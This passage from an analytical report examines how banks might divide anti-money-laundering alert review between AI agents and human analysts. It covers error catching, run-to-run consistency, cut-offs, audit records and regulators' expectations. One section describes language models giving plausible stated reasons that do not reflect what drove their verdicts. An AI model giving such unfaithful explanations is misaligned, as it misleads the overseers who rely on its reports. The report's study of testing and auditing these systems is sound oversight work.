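Sending fewer cases to reviewers works only if the bank can pick out the ones most likely to be wrong. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranked automated hiring decisions by how strongly each seemed biased. Reviewing the top 5% found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% in a random selection of the same size. If a bank could rank its AI's proposals equally well, the top 500 of 10,000 would contain 110 of the 200 errors. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors they see would stop 88 of them. Reviewing all 10,000 with a 60% catch rate would stop 120, but would take 20 times as many reviews. Compliance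 errors may be much harder to rank than hiring bias, because an AI that misreads a case may also assign high confidence to its proposal.

### Second reviewers

If two reviewers each catch 60% of 200 errors independently, together they catch 84%, and the number missed falls from 80 with one reviewer to 32 with two. In practice, they will tend to miss the same errors. Suppose half the errors are easy, with a 90% catch rate, and half are hard, with a 30% catch rate. One reviewer still catches 60% overall, but two catch only 75%, so they miss 50 errors.

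A second review of every alert doubles the labour. If either reviewer can overturn a proposal, it also nearly doubles the number of correct proposals they reject, from 98 to about 195. A bank might therefore reserve second reviews for account closures and reports. The second reviewer should not see the first one's decision, so that the two decisions are independent. Someone must then settle any disagreements.

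### Training and incentives

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on cases where the AI is known to be wrong, and ensuring that productivity targets don't hurt the careers of reviewers who override it. Planted errors are a ready source of such cases. The incentive may matter more than the training, given Green's doubts about training and Chen and colleagues' finding on conflicting interests. If an analyst's bonus depends on closing 60 alerts a day, the time each override takes makes the bonus harder to earn.

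*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that measures against automation bias can teach people to discount good output. It argues that Article 14 of the EU law may even encourage this because it singles out only one kind of bias. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment on people correcting AI-suggested labels, participants' attitudes towards AI predicted their success better than demographic factors did. A bank should therefore measure both the share of AI mistakes that reviewers catch and the number of correct proposals they overturn, and avoid rewarding staff for rejections alone.

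### Results that would favour each view

The case for universal human approval would be stronger if reviewers caught most planted errors, including omissions, while working at normal speed and after months in the job, and rarely overturned correct proposals. They would also need to do this for alerts the AI considers harmless, because opponents of universal approval would remove those alerts from human review.

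The case for letting AI close low-risk alerts depends on whether reviewers catch a larger share of errors when their queue is shorter. Suppose the AI closes 6,000 of the 10,000 alerts by itself, and only 20 of its 200 errors are among them. Those 20 escape review. If reviewers still catch just 60% of the other 180, they miss 72, for a total of 92 missed errors, compared with 80 when they review every alert. If their catch rate rises to 80%, the total falls to 56. The break-even catch rate is about 67%. A bank can test this for a few months by giving some reviewers the shorter queue and others the full one, with the same errors planted in both, while people continue to check the alerts left out of the shorter queue.

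A test of whether the AI may hold payments before a person reviews them should use holds it proposed wrongly. If reviewers approve 80 of 100 such holds beforehand, but a later review, helped by the customer's reply, releases 90 of the 100 within an hour, prior approval adds delay and little protection. If the later review takes three days, or customers cannot reach anyone, even a mediocre reviewer beforehand may do more good.

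## Do these boundaries make decisions more consistent?

A bank whose reviewers catch most of the AI's mistakes can still treat similar customers differently. "Consistent" can mean four things here, and a boundary between AI and people may improve one while making another worse:

- two reviewers reach the same decision on the same alert;
- the AI reaches the same decision when it processes the same alert again;
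- similar alerts end the same way whether the AI or a person decides them;
- decisions stay the same when the bank moves the boundary or changes the system.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose two reviewers independently review the same 1,000 alerts. Each escalates 100, and they make the same decision on 880, or 88%.

| | Reviewer B closes | Reviewer B escalates |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A closes | 840 | 60 |
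| Reviewer A escalates | 60 | 40 |

A and B agree so often mainly because both close nearly all alerts. Of the 100 alerts that A escalates, B escalates only 40. If each had picked 100 alerts at random, they would still have agreed on about 82% of all alerts, closing the same 81% and escalating the same 1%.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for chance. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then:

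κ = (p₀ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ) = (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so 0.33 is a poor result for two people who are supposed to apply the same policy.

Raw agreement overstates consistency more when an outcome is rarer. Swift puts the share of alerts that lead to a report at 2–10%. Two people who each reported a random 2% of alerts would agree on about 96% of them. But kappa also depends on how common the outcome is. Two reviewers who agree on 88% of alerts have a kappa of 0.76 if each escalates half of them, but a lower kappa if each escalates far fewer. A bank therefore shouldn't compare the kappa for structuring alerts with the kappa for staff messages if reviewers escalate very different shares of each. It should also report how often a second reviewer escalates an alert that the first one escalated, which is easier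 to understand.

During this test, the reviewers should not see the AI's recommendation, which could sway them both.

### How much professionals disagree

There seems to be no published figure for how often two money-laundering investigators agree on the same alert. One difficulty is that the standard is loose. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022), a review of detection methods, deliberately leaves "suspicious" vague to reflect the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards. Two investigators can therefore disagree about the hardware shop without either breaking a rule.

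The nearest evidence compares an AI's judgments with people's. *RiskTagger* (2025) describes a language-model agent that rates cryptocurrency accounts as high, medium, low or no risk of laundering. It agreed with human labels on 95 of 113 accounts, or 84%, but 78 of those 95 were low or no risk. The researchers settled the human labels by majority vote because they considered the judgment subjective and dependent on context. Some of the disagreements followed a pattern in which the agent rated accounts as no risk although they had dealt directly with accounts linked to a known theft, apparently because the sums were small.

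Studies of other professions suggest that managers underestimate disagreement. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this disagreement noise, which The Conversation explains as variation in decisions that are meant to be uniform. At one insurance company, underwriters who priced identical policies differed by a median of 55%, and claims adjusters who valued identical claims differed by 43%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected, the median answer was 10%. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* describes a study of judges in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

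These professionals were choosing amounts, so we can't use the percentages to work out how often investigators would disagree about closing or escalating an alert. But the percentages do make it unsafe to assume that investigators agree. If a bank requires a person to approve every closure, the outcome for the shop owner may depend partly on which analyst opens her alert. Letting AI close low-risk alerts would remove that element of chance for those alerts, if the AI gives consistent answers.

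### Whether the AI repeats its own decisions

A language model chooses each word from several likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random that choice is, and at zero the model picks the most likely word. A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random choices so that someone can repeat it.

Han tested the effect of these settings on 32 constructed cases, eight each from credit, trading, money laundering and portfolio management. A small model with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) decided each case five times, first as a single agent and then as a team of ten. The score was the share of runs that gave a case's most common verdict, averaged over the cases.

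With temperature at zero, both arrangements scored a perfect 1.000. With temperature left unset and a different seed for each run, the single agent scored 0.912 and the ten agents 0.794. With neither temperature nor seed set, the scores fell to 0.831 and 0.744. Even with a score of 0.912, the single agent gave more than one verdict on 13 of the 32 cases, and the ten agents did so on 21.

Larger commercial models were much more consistent when they answered in a single call. Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from its usual verdict once in 320 runs, and Claude Opus 5 did so once in 960. In that one run, Opus 5 referred a credit application that was a clear approval, and it gave a plausible reason. A reviewer who saw only that run would have had no reason to suspect that the verdict was due to chance.

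Setting temperature to zero does not remove all variation in a model's outputs, and some providers no longer allow it. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) points to research in which models set up to behave identically still varied between runs, partly because of tiny numerical differences in the computation. Larger models are not always more consistent. On the financial tasks in *LLM Output Drift* (2025), models with seven to eight billion parameters were fully consistent at temperature zero, while one with 120 billion was only 12.5% consistent.

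Agents that gather their own evidence have more opportunities to vary between runs. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, gave agents tools to check sanctions, look up the customer and calculate a risk score, then had them dismiss, investigate or escalate each of 50 synthetic compliance alerts. Among the models from 2025 and earlier that used the tools, Qwen 2.5 7B made the same decision in every run on all 50 alerts, Claude Sonnet 4 on 82% and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 68%.

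These figures depend on the number of runs. An agent that gives its usual answer 90% of the time, and one other answer otherwise, will be unanimous on 73% of cases over three runs but only 43% over eight. Qwen had eight runs per alert and the other two had three, so its result is stronger than it looks. But when the test software could not find a decision in an agent's output, it recorded "investigate", which may have made some agents look more consistent than they were.

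Newer models still sometimes make different decisions on the same case. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 synthetic cases, half of them compliance alerts. After he excluded incomplete records, 94–95% of runs gave the case's most common decision. If one of a case's three runs differs, agreement for that case falls to 67%, so a 94% average could mean that about one case in six received more than one decision.

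The agents followed the same path much less often, with only 45–52% of runs using a case's most common sequence of tools, inputs and results. In one data-quality case, Claude Sonnet 5 escalated in all three runs, but its search found no earlier cases in one run and a record of 50 similar ones in the other two. An agent could likewise close the shop's alert in two runs but read the insurance policy in only one. If the policy had lapsed, the agent could have discovered it only in that run.

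### Adding agents

In Han's larger arrangements, the first agents read the case and extract facts. Later agents work only from the reports passed to them, and the last one chooses the verdict. At temperature zero, a single agent and a ten-agent team using the same model each gave the same verdict every time they ran a case, but the two agreed on only 16 of 32 cases. A bank that divides alert triage among several agents may therefore change which alerts it escalates without changing its policy.

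Han then varied the number of agents, with temperature unset. The last column below shows how much verdicts differ between cases of the same type, from 0 if every case gets the same verdict to 1 if the verdicts are spread evenly across the options.

| Agents | Agreement with usual verdict | Cases with more than one verdict, out of 32 | Differentiation between cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.912 | 13 | 0.324 |
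| 5 | 0.750 | 25 | 0.336 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 21 | 0.367 |
| 20 | 0.869 | 13 | 0.264 |
| 30 | 0.800 | 21 | 0.286 |
| 40 | 0.875 | 14 | 0.086 |
| 50 | 0.850 | 18 | 0.086 |

Agreement dropped at five agents and was nearly back to its starting level at forty. But the single agent cleared some of the eight money-laundering cases and escalated others, while the forty agents escalated all eight. Much of the recovered agreement came from no longer telling cases apart, so a bank that checked only for consistency would have preferred forty agents to ten. Kennedys' *Cutting Through the Noise*, a law firm's article on insurance claims, quotes a 2003 definition that an expert must be "both discriminating and consistent".

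A single agent can fail in the same way. On 32 real credit applications at temperature zero, the small model produced identical output every time and approved all 32, including 12 that a conventional credit model had denied.

These tests cannot predict how a bank's own system would behave, because they used only eight money-laundering cases and most runs used models far weaker than those a bank would buy. Adding agents also added calls and text, so the tests cannot isolate the effect of passing reports down a chain. The differentiation score is also unstable with so few cases. For a model with eight billion parameters, one score was 0.214 when calculated from five runs and 0.414 when calculated from three. Han also tested Claude Sonnet 5 in three arrangements. It distinguished cases much better to begin with, but its score still fell by 68% in the largest arrangement.

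### Two alerts at the cut-off

Even if the AI and the reviewers are each consistent, similar customers can be treated differently because the AI closes some alerts and reviewers decide others. Suppose a bank lets its AI close alerts with less than a 0.1% chance of being reportable, the cut-off used earlier. The insurance policy and card sales explain the hardware shop's $37,500 in deposits, so its alert scores 0.09% and the AI closes it within seconds.

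A garden centre on the same street makes four deposits totalling $37,900 and has the same kind of policy, but one week of card sales is missing from the file. The garden centre scores 0.11%, so the alert goes to an analyst. She cannot explain the missing week and worries about being blamed if she closes the alert, so she escalates it. The committee files a report. The estimated risks of the two businesses differ by 0.02 percentage points, or one case in 5,000.

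The bank can fairly reply that any cutoff separates similar cases, as the $10,000 threshold for cash reports does. That justifies sending one alert to software and the other to a person, but the difference in outcome is defensible only if something in the files explains it. The bank could test this by giving the analyst the shop's file without its score. If she closes it, the missing week probably explains the difference. If she escalates it too, the shop avoided a report because its alert went to software. Another analyst might close both files, which would mean the garden centre's outcome depended on who reviewed it.

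One pair proves little, so the bank should repeat the exercise with, say, 200 alerts from just below the cut-off and 200 from just above it. Analysts decide all 400 without knowing which side each alert came from. If they escalate ten of the upper group and one of the lower, the cut-off separates alerts that analysts also treat differently. If they escalate ten from each, the AI is closing alerts that analysts would escalate as often as those above the cut-off. Either the analysts are too cautious or the AI is too lenient, and a senior investigator would have to examine the 20 escalated cases to find out which.

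Chance can also decide which side of the cut-off an alert falls on. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested five models that choose between fixed options, giving each the same 50 general questions twice. Four models made the same choice both times on every question, and the fifth did so on 96% of them. But the probabilities behind the choices changed slightly between runs, which adds some noise wherever a cut-off decides the next step. If the shop's score could come out anywhere between 0.08% and 0.12%, one run could close the alert and another could send it to a person. The bank should at least keep the first score, so that nobody can rerun an alert until they get the result they want.

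It would be better to treat cases on either side of the cut-off more alike than to send everything between 0.08% and 0.12% to a person, which would create the same problem at 0.08%. Just above the cut-off, the AI could recommend closing the alert, and an analyst could confirm this after checking two or three key records. The garden centre would then face a short check instead of a full investigation.

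The unequal treatment matters more when its effects last. If one of two similar payments is held for a day and the other goes through, the harm is limited and soon ends. But if two traders send the same joke and only one receives a warning, that warning may stay on the trader's record for years.

### When the boundary moves

Suppose the bank raises its cut-off from 0.1% to 0.2%. Of its 10,000 monthly alerts, 800 move from people to the AI. People used to escalate 40 of those 800, but the AI now closes all 800. If people used to escalate 600 alerts a month in total, one in 15 of those escalations has disappeared even though customers' conduct hasn't changed. The bank could still report that 99.6% of its decisions were unaffected.

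Reviewers' standards may also change. With the easiest alerts gone, their queue looks riskier, and they may start to judge each alert against the others that remain. An alert that seemed worrying among harmless ones may now seem ordinary. The bank can check for this by giving reviewers some alerts from before the change and comparing their decisions with the original ones.

Decisions can also change when the cut-offs stay the same. Han fitted a simple credit model to real applications, then refitted it with a third more data and the same cut-offs. The refitted model ranked applicants about as well as the original, but 23 of 1,937 decisions changed. All 23 applicants' original scores were within about 0.016 of a cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1, and their scores changed no more than a typical applicant's. The model had no randomness and no agents, so a bank cannot avoid the problem just by choosing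 simpler software.

### Four remedies compared

Of the four remedies, only written criteria directly make decisions more alike. The others mainly show where decisions differ. The bank could tell staff to close an alert if the deposits match card sales within a set margin and the insurance policy is in force, instead of telling them to escalate "unusual" cash. It should give the AI the same wording. This takes little effort, but a fixed test handles unusual cases badly, and the AI may not follow it. In one of Khatchadourian's synthetic tests, the rule was to escalate any mismatch of $10 or more between accounts, but a small model, Granite 4.1 3B, chose "investigate" for a $20 mismatch in all three runs.

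Overlap samples are alerts that two reviewers, or a reviewer and the AI, decide separately. One model is Kahneman's exercise at the insurance company, in which many underwriters set a value on the same highly realistic cases, as he told Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*. A bank could have a second reviewer decide 300 of the alerts that people already handle, which would take 100 hours at 20 minutes each. But with 300 alerts, the 95% interval around the two reviewers' kappa of 0.33 in the opening example would run from roughly 0.13 to 0.54. With 1,000 alerts, it would narrow to about 0.22 to 0.45, but the second reviews would take 333 hours.

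The 400-alert test at the cut-off is better value. People already review the alerts above the cut-off, so the bank pays for only 200 extra reviews, or about 67 hours. It is also the only one of the four remedies that compares both routes on the same alerts. A bank that can afford only one remedy should probably choose this test.

Recording why analysts override the AI helps the bank interpret disagreements. An analyst might reject the AI's proposal to close the shop's alert because the branch has heard that the owner is selling up. That disagreement is useful because she knows something the AI does not. If her reason is that she never trusts cash businesses, she is applying a different standard, and the written criteria should settle whether it is the right one. In the earlier example, reviewers rejected 218 proposals a month, so spending two minutes writing a reason for each would take about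 seven hours a month. But when the AI closes alerts by itself, nobody can override it, so these records cover only the alerts that a person reviews.

Re-testing means running the same set of old alerts before and after every change to the model, its instructions, the arrangement of agents or the cut-off. Khatchadourian suggests a protocol of recording what stays fixed, using the same number of runs each time, keeping every attempt and then reading the cases that changed. An average can hide changes that cancel out, such as one alert moving from "close" to "escalate" while another moves the other way.

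The test set also has to be large enough. If a change alters 1.2% of decisions, as in Han's credit model, a random set of 100 old alerts has about a 30% chance of showing no difference. Adding alerts near the cut-off makes the test more sensitive, but the bank should report them separately, since including them in the total would exaggerate the overall rate of change.

### When consistency repeats an error

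A system can make consistent decisions that are often wrong. Khatchadourian compared two gates, which are systems that allow a banking assistant's action, block it or send it for review. He tested both gates three times on each of 108 constructed situations with known correct answers.

| Measure | Language model that writes out its decision | Jev, a model that picks from fixed options |
|---|---|---|
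| Runs that gave the situation's most common verdict | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Verdicts that matched the rules | 82.6% | 54.5% |
| Situations it got wrong in every run | 9 | 46 |

Jev never allowed an action that the rules forbade, but it allowed 36 of 108 requests that lacked the necessary evidence and blocked 40 of 107 that the rules permitted. Some mismatches were harmless, because blocking an action and sending it for review both stop it. Even so, a bank choosing the more consistent gate would have got the one that broke the rules more often.

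Jev's consistency also depended on receiving exactly the same input. In a separate test, Khatchadourian changed only the data's formatting. Beyond the normal variation between runs, this changed Jev's decisions about eight percentage points more than the other gate's. Two identical customers might therefore get different decisions if a bank's branches store their records in different formats.

Some variation between reviewers can protect a bank. Suppose a launderer triggers five alerts in a year, and each goes to a different reviewer with a 40% chance of wrongly closing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five close their alerts is about 1%. An AI that always accepts an insurance policy as an explanation would close all five, and so would five reviewers who followed a written rule to accept it. Criteria that make people more consistent can therefore remove this protection.

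But that variation also harms honest customers. If each review has a 5% chance of ending in a needless escalation, a shop owner with five alerts a year has a 23% chance of at least one. A bank that wants a second chance to catch launderers can re-examine a random sample of closed alerts, which is fairer than letting reviewers apply different standards.

Any test of consistency should include alerts with different correct answers. A system that closes every alert is perfectly consistent, and if every test alert is harmless, it will also appear to be always right. The bank can detect such a system by adding old alerts that investigators found to be reportable.

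## Can the firm explain a decision to its regulator later?

Suppose a bank closes the alert on the hardware shop, and a year later police charge the owner with depositing a drug dealer's takings. An examiner asks why the bank closed the alert. If an AI took part in the decision, the examiner may also ask why the bank trusted it with that role.

To explain why it closed the alert, the bank needs the facts it had that day, what the AI and the analyst concluded from them, and who made the decision. To justify the AI's role, it needs the test results, the limits on which alerts the AI could handle, and the name of whoever approved those limits. That evidence must date from before the closure, because reviewing a sample of closed alerts six months later does not show what managers knew when they relied on the AI.

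The firm needs to be able to explain both the individual decision and the AI's role, because neither explanation can replace the other. Even if US Bank's analysts had explained every alert they closed, the bank could not have defended the caps that kept other alerts from reaching them. A clean sample of 3,000 closures may show that it was reasonable to trust an AI, but it would not show why the AI accepted a forged insurance certificate from a particular customer.

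### What each arrangement leaves behind

An analyst who works without AI usually leaves a short note, such as "deposits consistent with business". The note may omit most of what the analyst looked at, but the bank can ask the analyst about the rest until the analyst forgets the case or leaves.

When an analyst adopts an AI's recommendation, the file contains the AI's reasons and the analyst's approval, but the approval doesn't prove that the analyst checked anything. If the analyst pastes the AI's text into the closing note, the note looks like a second opinion even though it only repeats the AI's. The bank should therefore save the AI's original output separately from the final note, along with a log of the records the analyst opened.

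An AI that closes an alert by itself can leave the most detailed file, with every search, document and draft. But if the file doesn't show whether the AI took into account that an insurance policy had expired, the bank can't ask a reviewer, because no person reviewed the alert.

Ranking alerts leaves the smallest record of how each one was handled. If the AI ranks the shop's alert 480th and analysts stop at 400, the file contains a score but no decision or reason. The bank should at least save each day's ranking and record where the analysts stopped, so that it can show why nobody read the alert.

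### A complete record for the shop's alert

In the example below, the AI recommends closing the alert, and the analyst agrees but finds a mistake in its reasoning.

| Part of the record | Entry for the shop |
|---|---|
| Evidence seen | Copies of the four deposits ($37,500 in total), a year of cash and card takings, and the insurance policy on file |
| Evidence missing | A renewal certificate for the policy, which expired in June |
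| Rule | Structuring filter, version 14: three or more cash deposits between $7,000 and $10,000 within two weeks |
| AI version | The model's name and dated release, version 6 of the bank's instructions, the settings and the available tools |
| AI output, unedited | Close the alert, because the policy covers no more than $10,000 in the till overnight and cash takings rose in line with card sales |
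| Reviewer's change and reason | The analyst closed the alert but corrected the reason: the policy had expired, and the branch obtained a renewal with the same limit |
| Time | AI finished at 06:04 on Wednesday; analyst opened the policy at 10:12, received the renewal on Thursday at 15:30 and closed the alert at 15:41 |
| Permission used | The agent could read and recommend; the analyst closed the case under her own login |

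The bank should store copies of the evidence instead of links to the customer's file. A year later, that file will contain the renewed policy, so an examiner who followed a link could wrongly conclude that the AI had seen a valid one. The record should also include searches that found nothing, because the absence of earlier alerts may have influenced the decision.

The permission entry connects the case to the AI's role. It should lead to the version of the agent's approved profile that applied on that Thursday, including its tests and its owner's signature.

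The records are cheap to store, since 10,000 alerts a month would take up about 20 gigabytes at an assumed two megabytes each. Privacy is the bigger concern, because the bank now has a second copy of its customers' financial details and of its suspicions about them. It needs to restrict access to these records as tightly as access to the case system.

### Why an AI's reasons may not explain its answer

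A simple credit model multiplies each fact about an applicant by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the bank can calculate exactly how much each fact contributed. A language model doesn't provide that breakdown. It generates its explanation word by word, as it does its verdict, and the explanation can sound convincing whether or not the facts in it affected the verdict.

Suppose analysts closed nearly every past alert from shops in the owner's postcode, and the model learned that pattern. It might recommend closing her alert mainly because of the postcode, but write that the insurance policy explains the deposits. Both the policy and its $10,000 limit are real, so an analyst who checks them will find nothing wrong.

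Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Han's case for limiting what an AI can do rests partly on earlier work on unfaithful explanations, including Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). But a bank can also test the reasons an AI gives.

### Changing the facts to test the reasons

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* describes a system that must cite evidence for its recommendations and then undergoes such tests. For each alert, software gathers a small set of policy documents, customer details, transactions and similar past cases, and gives every item an identifier. A language model recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert. It must cite an item in each paragraph of its reasons, and list both the evidence against its recommendation and any evidence that is missing. A program then checks for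 citations of items that don't exist and for amounts or dates that don't match the evidence. If it finds any, the model has to try again.

The system then runs two kinds of counterfactual check, which change the facts to see what happens. One looks for a small, plausible change that should reverse the recommendation, such as removing a link to a risky counterparty. The other removes an important piece of cited evidence and runs the model again. For the shop, the software would delete the insurance policy. If the model still cited the policy or gave the same explanation, that would show its explanation did not depend on the policy.

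The researchers used SynthAML10, a public set of 20,000 artificial alerts and more than 16 million artificial transactions modelled on data from the Danish bank Spar Nord. They also used AMLSim, a simulator that plants known laundering patterns among ordinary payments. They trained on earlier alerts and tested on later ones. In the table, precision is the share of escalated alerts that were suspicious, and recall is the share of suspicious alerts that the system escalated.

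| System | Precision | Recall | Cited items that exist | Sentences the cited evidence supports | Reacted properly to removed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.18 | 0.78 | – | – | – |
| Machine learning on alert statistics | 0.42 | 0.66 | – | – | – |
| Machine learning on payment networks | 0.46 | 0.71 | – | – | – |
| Language model alone | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| With evidence bundle | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
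| With bundle and counterfactual checks | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

The evidence bundle accounted for most of the improvement in citations, and the counterfactual checks did more for faithfulness. But the citation validity score of 0.98 measures only whether the cited items exist, and a high score is easy to achieve when a program rejects citations of items that don't. The faithfulness score of 0.76 is more informative. It means that in about a quarter of the tests, the full system failed to respond properly when it lost evidence it had treated as important.

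Even the full system would be poorly suited to closing alerts on its own, because it failed to escalate a quarter of the suspicious ones. It also got numbers or dates wrong at a rate of 0.03. If that is a share of alerts, a bank with 10,000 alerts a month would have about 300 records a month with such an error.

The removal test cannot reveal a reason the model never mentioned. Deleting the insurance policy shows whether the policy mattered, but the bank would have to change the shop's postcode to find out whether the postcode did. The researchers describe a related test, in which irrelevant changes should not affect the decision, but report no result for it. If the recommendation stays the same without the policy, it may still be faithful, because the card sales alone might justify closing the alert. In that case, the model should stop citing the policy and rely on the sales.

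A separate rules engine or scoring model determines whether a proposed change would reverse the outcome. A high score on the search for such changes may therefore show that the language model agrees with that program. The full system scored only 0.58.

The data is another limitation. The researchers wrote the policy documents themselves and generated the past case notes from tidy data, whereas a real file might contain a badly scanned insurance policy and conflicting notes from two analysts. The artificial alerts were labelled only as suspicious or normal, so the researchers had to define the "monitor" category themselves. They don't name the language models they used or give margins of error, and no investigators judged the explanations. They recommend that a bank first run such a system on its own past alerts without acting on the results.

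### The verifiability gap

Han's term for a shortage of evidence is the verifiability gap. In simplified notation, if R is the evidence that a decision requires and V is the evidence that the bank can still produce, the gap is:

G = max(0, R − V)

R grows with the authority the bank has given the AI, so the same model with the same logs may have no gap when it recommends closing an alert and a large one when it closes the alert itself. R also depends on who is asking and what standard of proof they apply. V can shrink over time as systems change. Han argues that a bank should never give an AI more authority than its evidence can support. To close a gap, the bank can require human approval, keep better records of how the AI reached each decision, or preserve the system so someone can rerun it.

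Even if the shop owner is honest and the AI closed her alert for a good reason, the bank still has a gap if it cannot show what that reason was. An AI can also pass every fairness test and leave no usable evidence about any single customer.

More records do not always make an explanation stronger. Han models an explanation's strength as coverage multiplied by faithfulness, both between 0 and 1. If a bank has records of 90% of the steps that mattered but their faithfulness is only 0.5, the strength is 0.45. Recording the remaining steps would raise it only to 0.5. If the AI's stated reasons have no connection to its decisions, storing more of them adds nothing.

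Han also uses information theory to set a minimum for what the bank must keep. If T is the process that led to a decision, Y is the decision and B is the stored record, then:

H(B) ≥ H(T | Y)

H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose the AI could have reached "close" in eight equally likely ways that differ in substance. The word "close" does not show which one it took, so the record needs at least three bits of information to identify it, since 2³ = 8. Three bits may still not be enough, because they could be about something else.

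Each agent that summarises material for the next one can raise this minimum. Suppose one agent finds a week missing from the card sales but reports only that "takings look normal". The agent that recommends closing the alert does not receive that fact, so its reasons will not mention the missing week. The bank can recover the fact only if it kept the earlier agent's input as well as its report.

The formulas show what kind of evidence to keep, but a bank can't use them to calculate its gap for a real alert. The experiments test only whether a bank can reproduce past decisions. Han did not measure how faithful any explanation was.

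### Re-running an old decision

A system has historical reproducibility if re-running a past case today gives the decision recorded at the time. A system that has changed since then can fail this test even if it now gives the same answer every time.

Han gave the same 32 invented financial cases to four successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus, which came out over 185 days. Each release decided each case three times, and the first release's usual verdicts served as the historical record. The second release matched all 32 verdicts, a score of 1.000, and the third matched 29, a score of 0.906. The fourth also departed from some of the original verdicts, but in different cases from the third, so a bank could not have used the overall score to find the decisions that needed checking.

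Every changed verdict was more cautious than the original, for example "hold" instead of "buy". The new verdicts may have been better, but they were not what the earlier system had decided. Three changes in 32 cases give only a rough estimate of how often verdicts change, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 25%. Han's cases were also not a random sample of a bank's work.

A provider can also remove settings needed for a faithful re-run, however carefully a bank keeps its records. When Han tried to run Claude Opus 5 at a temperature of zero, which limits random variation, the request returned an error because Anthropic had withdrawn the setting.

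Much simpler software has the same problem. In Han's credit study (see the section on consistency), refitting a five-variable model changed 23 of 1,937 decisions. One of those applicants scored 0.5580 under the old model, just above the 0.55 cut-off for denial, and 0.5488 under the new one, which meant referral to a person. Each version returned the same score every time it ran.

If the bank had kept only the new model, it could not have reproduced the denial. It could have explained why the new model would refer the applicant, but that would not explain why it had turned the applicant down. Han used the old model to recover the original score, then tested the stated reasons by changing one fact at a time. Each of three changes turned the denial into a referral, as expected if the stated reasons were correct.

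As Khatchadourian's tests showed, an AI can also reach the same verdict in different ways. In Han's study, a ten-agent team decided each of the 32 cases ten times. The verdict varied in 25 cases and stayed the same in seven, but the agents' written reports differed between runs in all 32. Some of the differences may have been only in wording.

If many firms rely on one provider, they could simultaneously lose the ability to re-run decisions. Han examined 24.4 million US mortgage applications from 2019 to 2023 and found that two underwriting systems evaluated 78% to 90% of the automated decisions each year. The data does not show whether any lender lost the ability to reproduce its decisions.

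### Nobody can re-run an analyst either

A bank might object that this standard is unfair, because it cannot send an analyst back to last March to decide a case again. It might add that regulators have always relied on notes and documents to review analysts' decisions, so a full record of an AI's decision should be enough too.

The objection has some force, and Han's framework is compatible with it, because the standard of proof determines whether an examiner needs an explanation, a re-run or both. People can also give reasons that aren't their real ones. An analyst may close an alert because she is behind on her target and then write that the deposits match the business. At US Bank, an employee knowingly recorded a false reason in the minutes. An examiner who wants to know whether the bank had a reasonable basis for closing the shop's alert would learn more from the deposits, card sales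 and renewed policy than from a re-run.

But a record alone may not show how far a mistake spread. Suppose the bank discovers that the AI closed an alert because it accepted a forged insurance certificate. The bank can search the AI's written reasons for other closures that mention insurance. If those reasons don't reflect why the AI actually closed the alerts, the search will miss some that it closed because of a certificate but explained in another way. If the old system is still available, the bank could rerun past cases without the certificates and see which decisions change.

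How much to preserve depends on the software. A fixed rule or a five-variable credit model takes up almost no space, so a bank should keep every old version. It usually can't keep a copy of a language model that runs on a provider's computers, but it can run the removal test on a sample of decisions while the model is still available and store the results. For a bank whose AI closes 6,000 alerts a month, a 2% sample is 120 cases. If the bank can neither keep the model nor test it in time, it has a good reason to let the AI recommend closing alerts but not close them. Han also suggests running a model on the bank's own computers.

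### What US regulators expect firms to keep

US law requires much less than the record described above. FinCEN and the bank supervisors said in their 2025 answers that a bank does not have to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. FinCEN had encouraged banks to do so since 2006 but never required it. If a bank does document the decision, a short statement will usually be enough, though a complex investigation may need more.

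The bureau was responding to complaints that banks had to document too much. According to JD Supra, enforcement lawyers had sometimes second-guessed banks' decisions not to report when those decisions lacked exhaustive justification, so banks spent heavily on paperwork to protect themselves. Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* quotes a Treasury official acknowledging the industry's complaint about an "increasingly onerous level of documentation".

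That reasoning applies less well to AI, which can save its evidence and draft a note in seconds. The bank still needs controls that are "reasonably designed to identify and report suspicious activity", in FinCEN's words. If its AI closed 6,000 alerts a month and kept no records, the bank might not break any rule about documenting individual decisions. But it would have little to show an examiner who doubted that its controls worked, and its own staff could not properly check a sample of the closures.

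FINRA (2025) says brokers "may want to consider" storing prompts and outputs "for accountability and troubleshooting" and tracking which version of a model they used and when. Debevoise notes that this is considerably more specific than the previous year's report, but FINRA presents the steps as suggestions rather than new duties. FINRA also warns that an AI agent's many steps can make outcomes hard to trace, and suggests firms consider how to track what agents do and decide.

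Existing recordkeeping rules bind brokers. In *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms’ Use of GenAI*, Plyler (2025) explains that a chatbot's messages may count as correspondence or as retail or institutional communications, depending on who receives them. The firm must review and retain each message under the rules for its category. A chatbot's message asking a customer to explain a trade could therefore fall under these rules, but logging the prompt behind it is only recommended.

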